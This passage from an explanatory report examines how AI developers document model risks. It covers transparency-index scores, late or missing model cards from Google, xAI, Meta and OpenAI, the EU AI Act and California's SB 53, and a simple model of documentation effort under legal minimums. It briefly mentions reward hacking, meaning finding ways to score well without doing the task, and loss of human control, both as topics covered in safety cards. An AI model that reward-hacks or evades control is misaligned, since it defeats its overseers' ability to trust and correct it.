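Scores on the risk questions differ more by type of customer than by rank. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses (IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon) averaged 60%, and the other nine averaged 20%. Business customers may ask for this information before they sign a contract, which would raise the value of documentation, b. A sample of thirteen companies is too small to establish that either, but it fits with what Chae and colleagues found, that safety wording depends more on the developer than on a model's popularity.

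The seven companies that prepared their own reports averaged 49% on risks, while the six that left the work to the researchers averaged 13%. Among those that declined to prepare a report, one said its team was too busy, and another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses.

The index ranks companies on disclosure, so it partly turns documentation into a ranked task. Five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all finished in the middle of the overall ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low place but gain little from a high one. Companies can also refuse to compete. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025.

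### Late, thin and missing cards

The two companies with the most private versions on Arena in early 2025 both released models with little documentation that spring. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card, although it advertised the model's lead on common benchmarks. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* described Gemini 2.5 Pro as the world's best model by many accounts. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

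Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the launch. According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), Google said that the model was still a preview and that it would publish one fuller report for each family of models. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, suspected that Google had not finished its safety tests, but acknowledged that it might have adopted a new policy of withholding results. Unfinished tests would be a fairly clear case of effort substitution by a leader, but a policy of withholding results would not.

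A longer report appeared in late June. Sixty UK lawmakers later accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promise (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined the model.

Meta's card for Llama 4, released after its 27 private tests, was about as short as Google's and drew similar criticism. This coincidence is suggestive, but it involves only two companies, and both had the staff to write a longer card.

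OpenAI's releases that year suggest the opposite. Its card for Deep Research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, came weeks after the launch. In April it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, explaining that this was "not a frontier model" because its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. It did publish a safety report for those two. Among OpenAI's own models, then, the higher-scoring ones had more documentation, as one would expect from the 2023 pledge.

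xAI had topped Arena in March 2025 with Grok 3. That July it released Grok 4 without a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, denied that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. If he was right, lack of testing time doesn't explain the missing card, since xAI already had something to write up.

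In August, xAI published a safety policy and then released a coding model that broke it, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. The company's documentation later improved. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of human control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Later cards gave more attention to performance. The Grok 4.5 card describes its main purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes corrections made five days after its original date to several test results, including one on self-harm.

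Companies further behind have also published little. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 31 had published safety results that a reader could match to the model, and only nine had them by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately. They could be publishing little because they are behind, since the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, but they also face different laws and customers than American companies do. Alibaba, one of the nine, also led the second edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard when it opened, so whether a company counts as leading depends on which ranking it is trying to win.

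Journalists and watchdogs pay most attention to famous companies, and hardly anyone reports when a small company leaves the risk section out of its model card. These cases therefore can't show how often leaders skimp on documentation compared with laggards.

### Detailed cards from leading companies

Some of the most detailed model cards also come from companies near the top. The *AI Transparency Atlas* compared recent documents from Google, xAI, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and found the most extensive safety evaluations in OpenAI's material on GPT-5, which covers biological risks, cyberattacks, deception and tests by several outside organizations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 gave the most detail about the system itself, with sections on reward hacking (finding ways to score well without doing the task) and on attempts to study the model's internal workings.

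Google's behavior changed too. It released a leading model without a card in March 2025, but Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro, another leading model, to 18 November 2025, the day of its launch. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 also has detailed sections on safety. A theory based only on whether a company is ahead can't explain the change, although public criticism between the two releases might.

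A long model card doesn't make risks easy to compare across companies. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) points out that companies often run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings. A company can therefore publish hundreds of results and leave out a test on which a rival did better.

### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), compared in the table, now require some of this documentation. Both use the number of calculations in a model's training as a rough measure of how powerful it could be.

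| | EU AI Act | California's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers must assess severe risks | Those whose models took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which the Act presumes to pose a systemic risk | Those whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations and whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| Lighter duties | Other general-purpose models: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Smaller developers above 10²⁶ calculations: a public report on matters such as intended uses |
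| Main readers of the risk documentation | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Open-source models | Exempt from the first two lighter duties, unless they pose a systemic risk | No exemption |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

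In the EU, a developer can meet these duties with a public model card that contains fairly little detail. The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks developers of systemic-risk models to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They have to publish a summary only where the public needs it to assess or reduce the risks. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) notes that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favor this kind of private disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that companies that signed the code scored slightly higher on transparency, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

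California's Act affects model cards more directly. A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including any role outside evaluators played, no later than the day it releases a model, and can do so in the model card. If the Act had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro and treated the public preview as a release, Google would have violated it by publishing the card three weeks late. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings developers' situation closer to the assumption in voluntary disclosure theory that anything a company reports is true.

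A large developer must also publish and follow its own safety framework. xAI (2025) updated its framework two days before the Act took effect and declared that it complied. xAI had already documented Grok 4.1, so the law may not be the only reason its cards improved. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) report in *Trust but Verify* that the Act has inspired similar rules in New York and Illinois.

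OpenAI's compliance with the framework rule is disputed. In May 2026 the company published a framework that promised to put each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied, and it had assessed the models under a separate framework, but the Midas Project points out that this framework doesn't cover loss of control.

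### How little the laws affect open leaderboards

Most models on the Open LLM Leaderboard would fall well below the thresholds for severe risks. A common estimate of the calculations in training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model reads. Meta trained Llama-3-70B, whose chat version came second when the second edition opened, on about 15 trillion tokens:

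6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is below the EU threshold and about a sixteenth of California's. Even the second-best model on the leaderboard would therefore not have needed a risk assessment under either law if the laws had applied at the time.

The law would require even less of Mia. The European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A merge takes almost none, so the law doesn't require her to copy the warnings for the models she merged, even if her model has the same faults.

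The EU exemption for open-source models applies only when the developer releases the weights under a free and open licence and publishes information on the model's design and use. Even then, the developer must have a copyright policy and summarize its training data, but users would learn little from either about the risk of the model giving wrong drug doses.

### Documentation above the legal minimum

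Tournament theory assumes that a developer can choose how much to document. A legal minimum removes that choice only up to a point. Let r_min be the least documentation the law allows. If the penalty is large enough to make everyone comply, each developer in the earlier example writes the larger of two amounts:

documentation = max(r_min, (b − k·m) / (1 − k²))

The table applies different minimums to the earlier pair of developers, one near the top (m = 1.5) and one further down (m = 0.6), again with b = 1 and k = 0.5:

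| Legal minimum | Developer near the top | Developer further down |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 for both | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| 1 for both | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, but only for the developer near the top | 1.00 | 0.93 |

A minimum of 0.6 narrows the difference but doesn't remove it. It also leads the developer near the top to reduce its effort on the ranked score from 1.33 to 1.20, while the other developer changes nothing.

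The last row is closest to current laws, because their thresholds mostly affect large developers with powerful models. Such a rule can make leaders document risks more than trailing companies do, even if competition still gives leaders the stronger reason to neglect documentation. A researcher who compared only the finished cards might conclude that leaders care more about risk.

A minimum is effective if the fine for breaking it outweighs what the developer gains by writing less, even if the fine doesn't cover the whole cost of documentation. In this example, the developer near the top gains about 0.03 units by writing less than the minimum when it is 0.6, and about 0.17 when it is 1. California's maximum fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the full duties, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

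Companies can also influence the minimum. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened California's bill after industry lobbying. And because a large developer writes the framework it must follow, it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less, or by making vague promises that are harder to break. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) found that five leading companies had published fuller frameworks as US and EU deadlines approached. But these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits.

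*xAI v. Bonta* (Simpson, 2026) describes xAI's lawsuit to block a separate California law that requires disclosures about training data. When a company sues to avoid publishing information, a lack of time to write it down is probably not the only reason.

California's minimum also leaves out most of what Hugging Face's template covers. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A leading company must assess whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon, but this law does not require it to disclose that the model works worse in some languages or gives individual patients poor medical advice.
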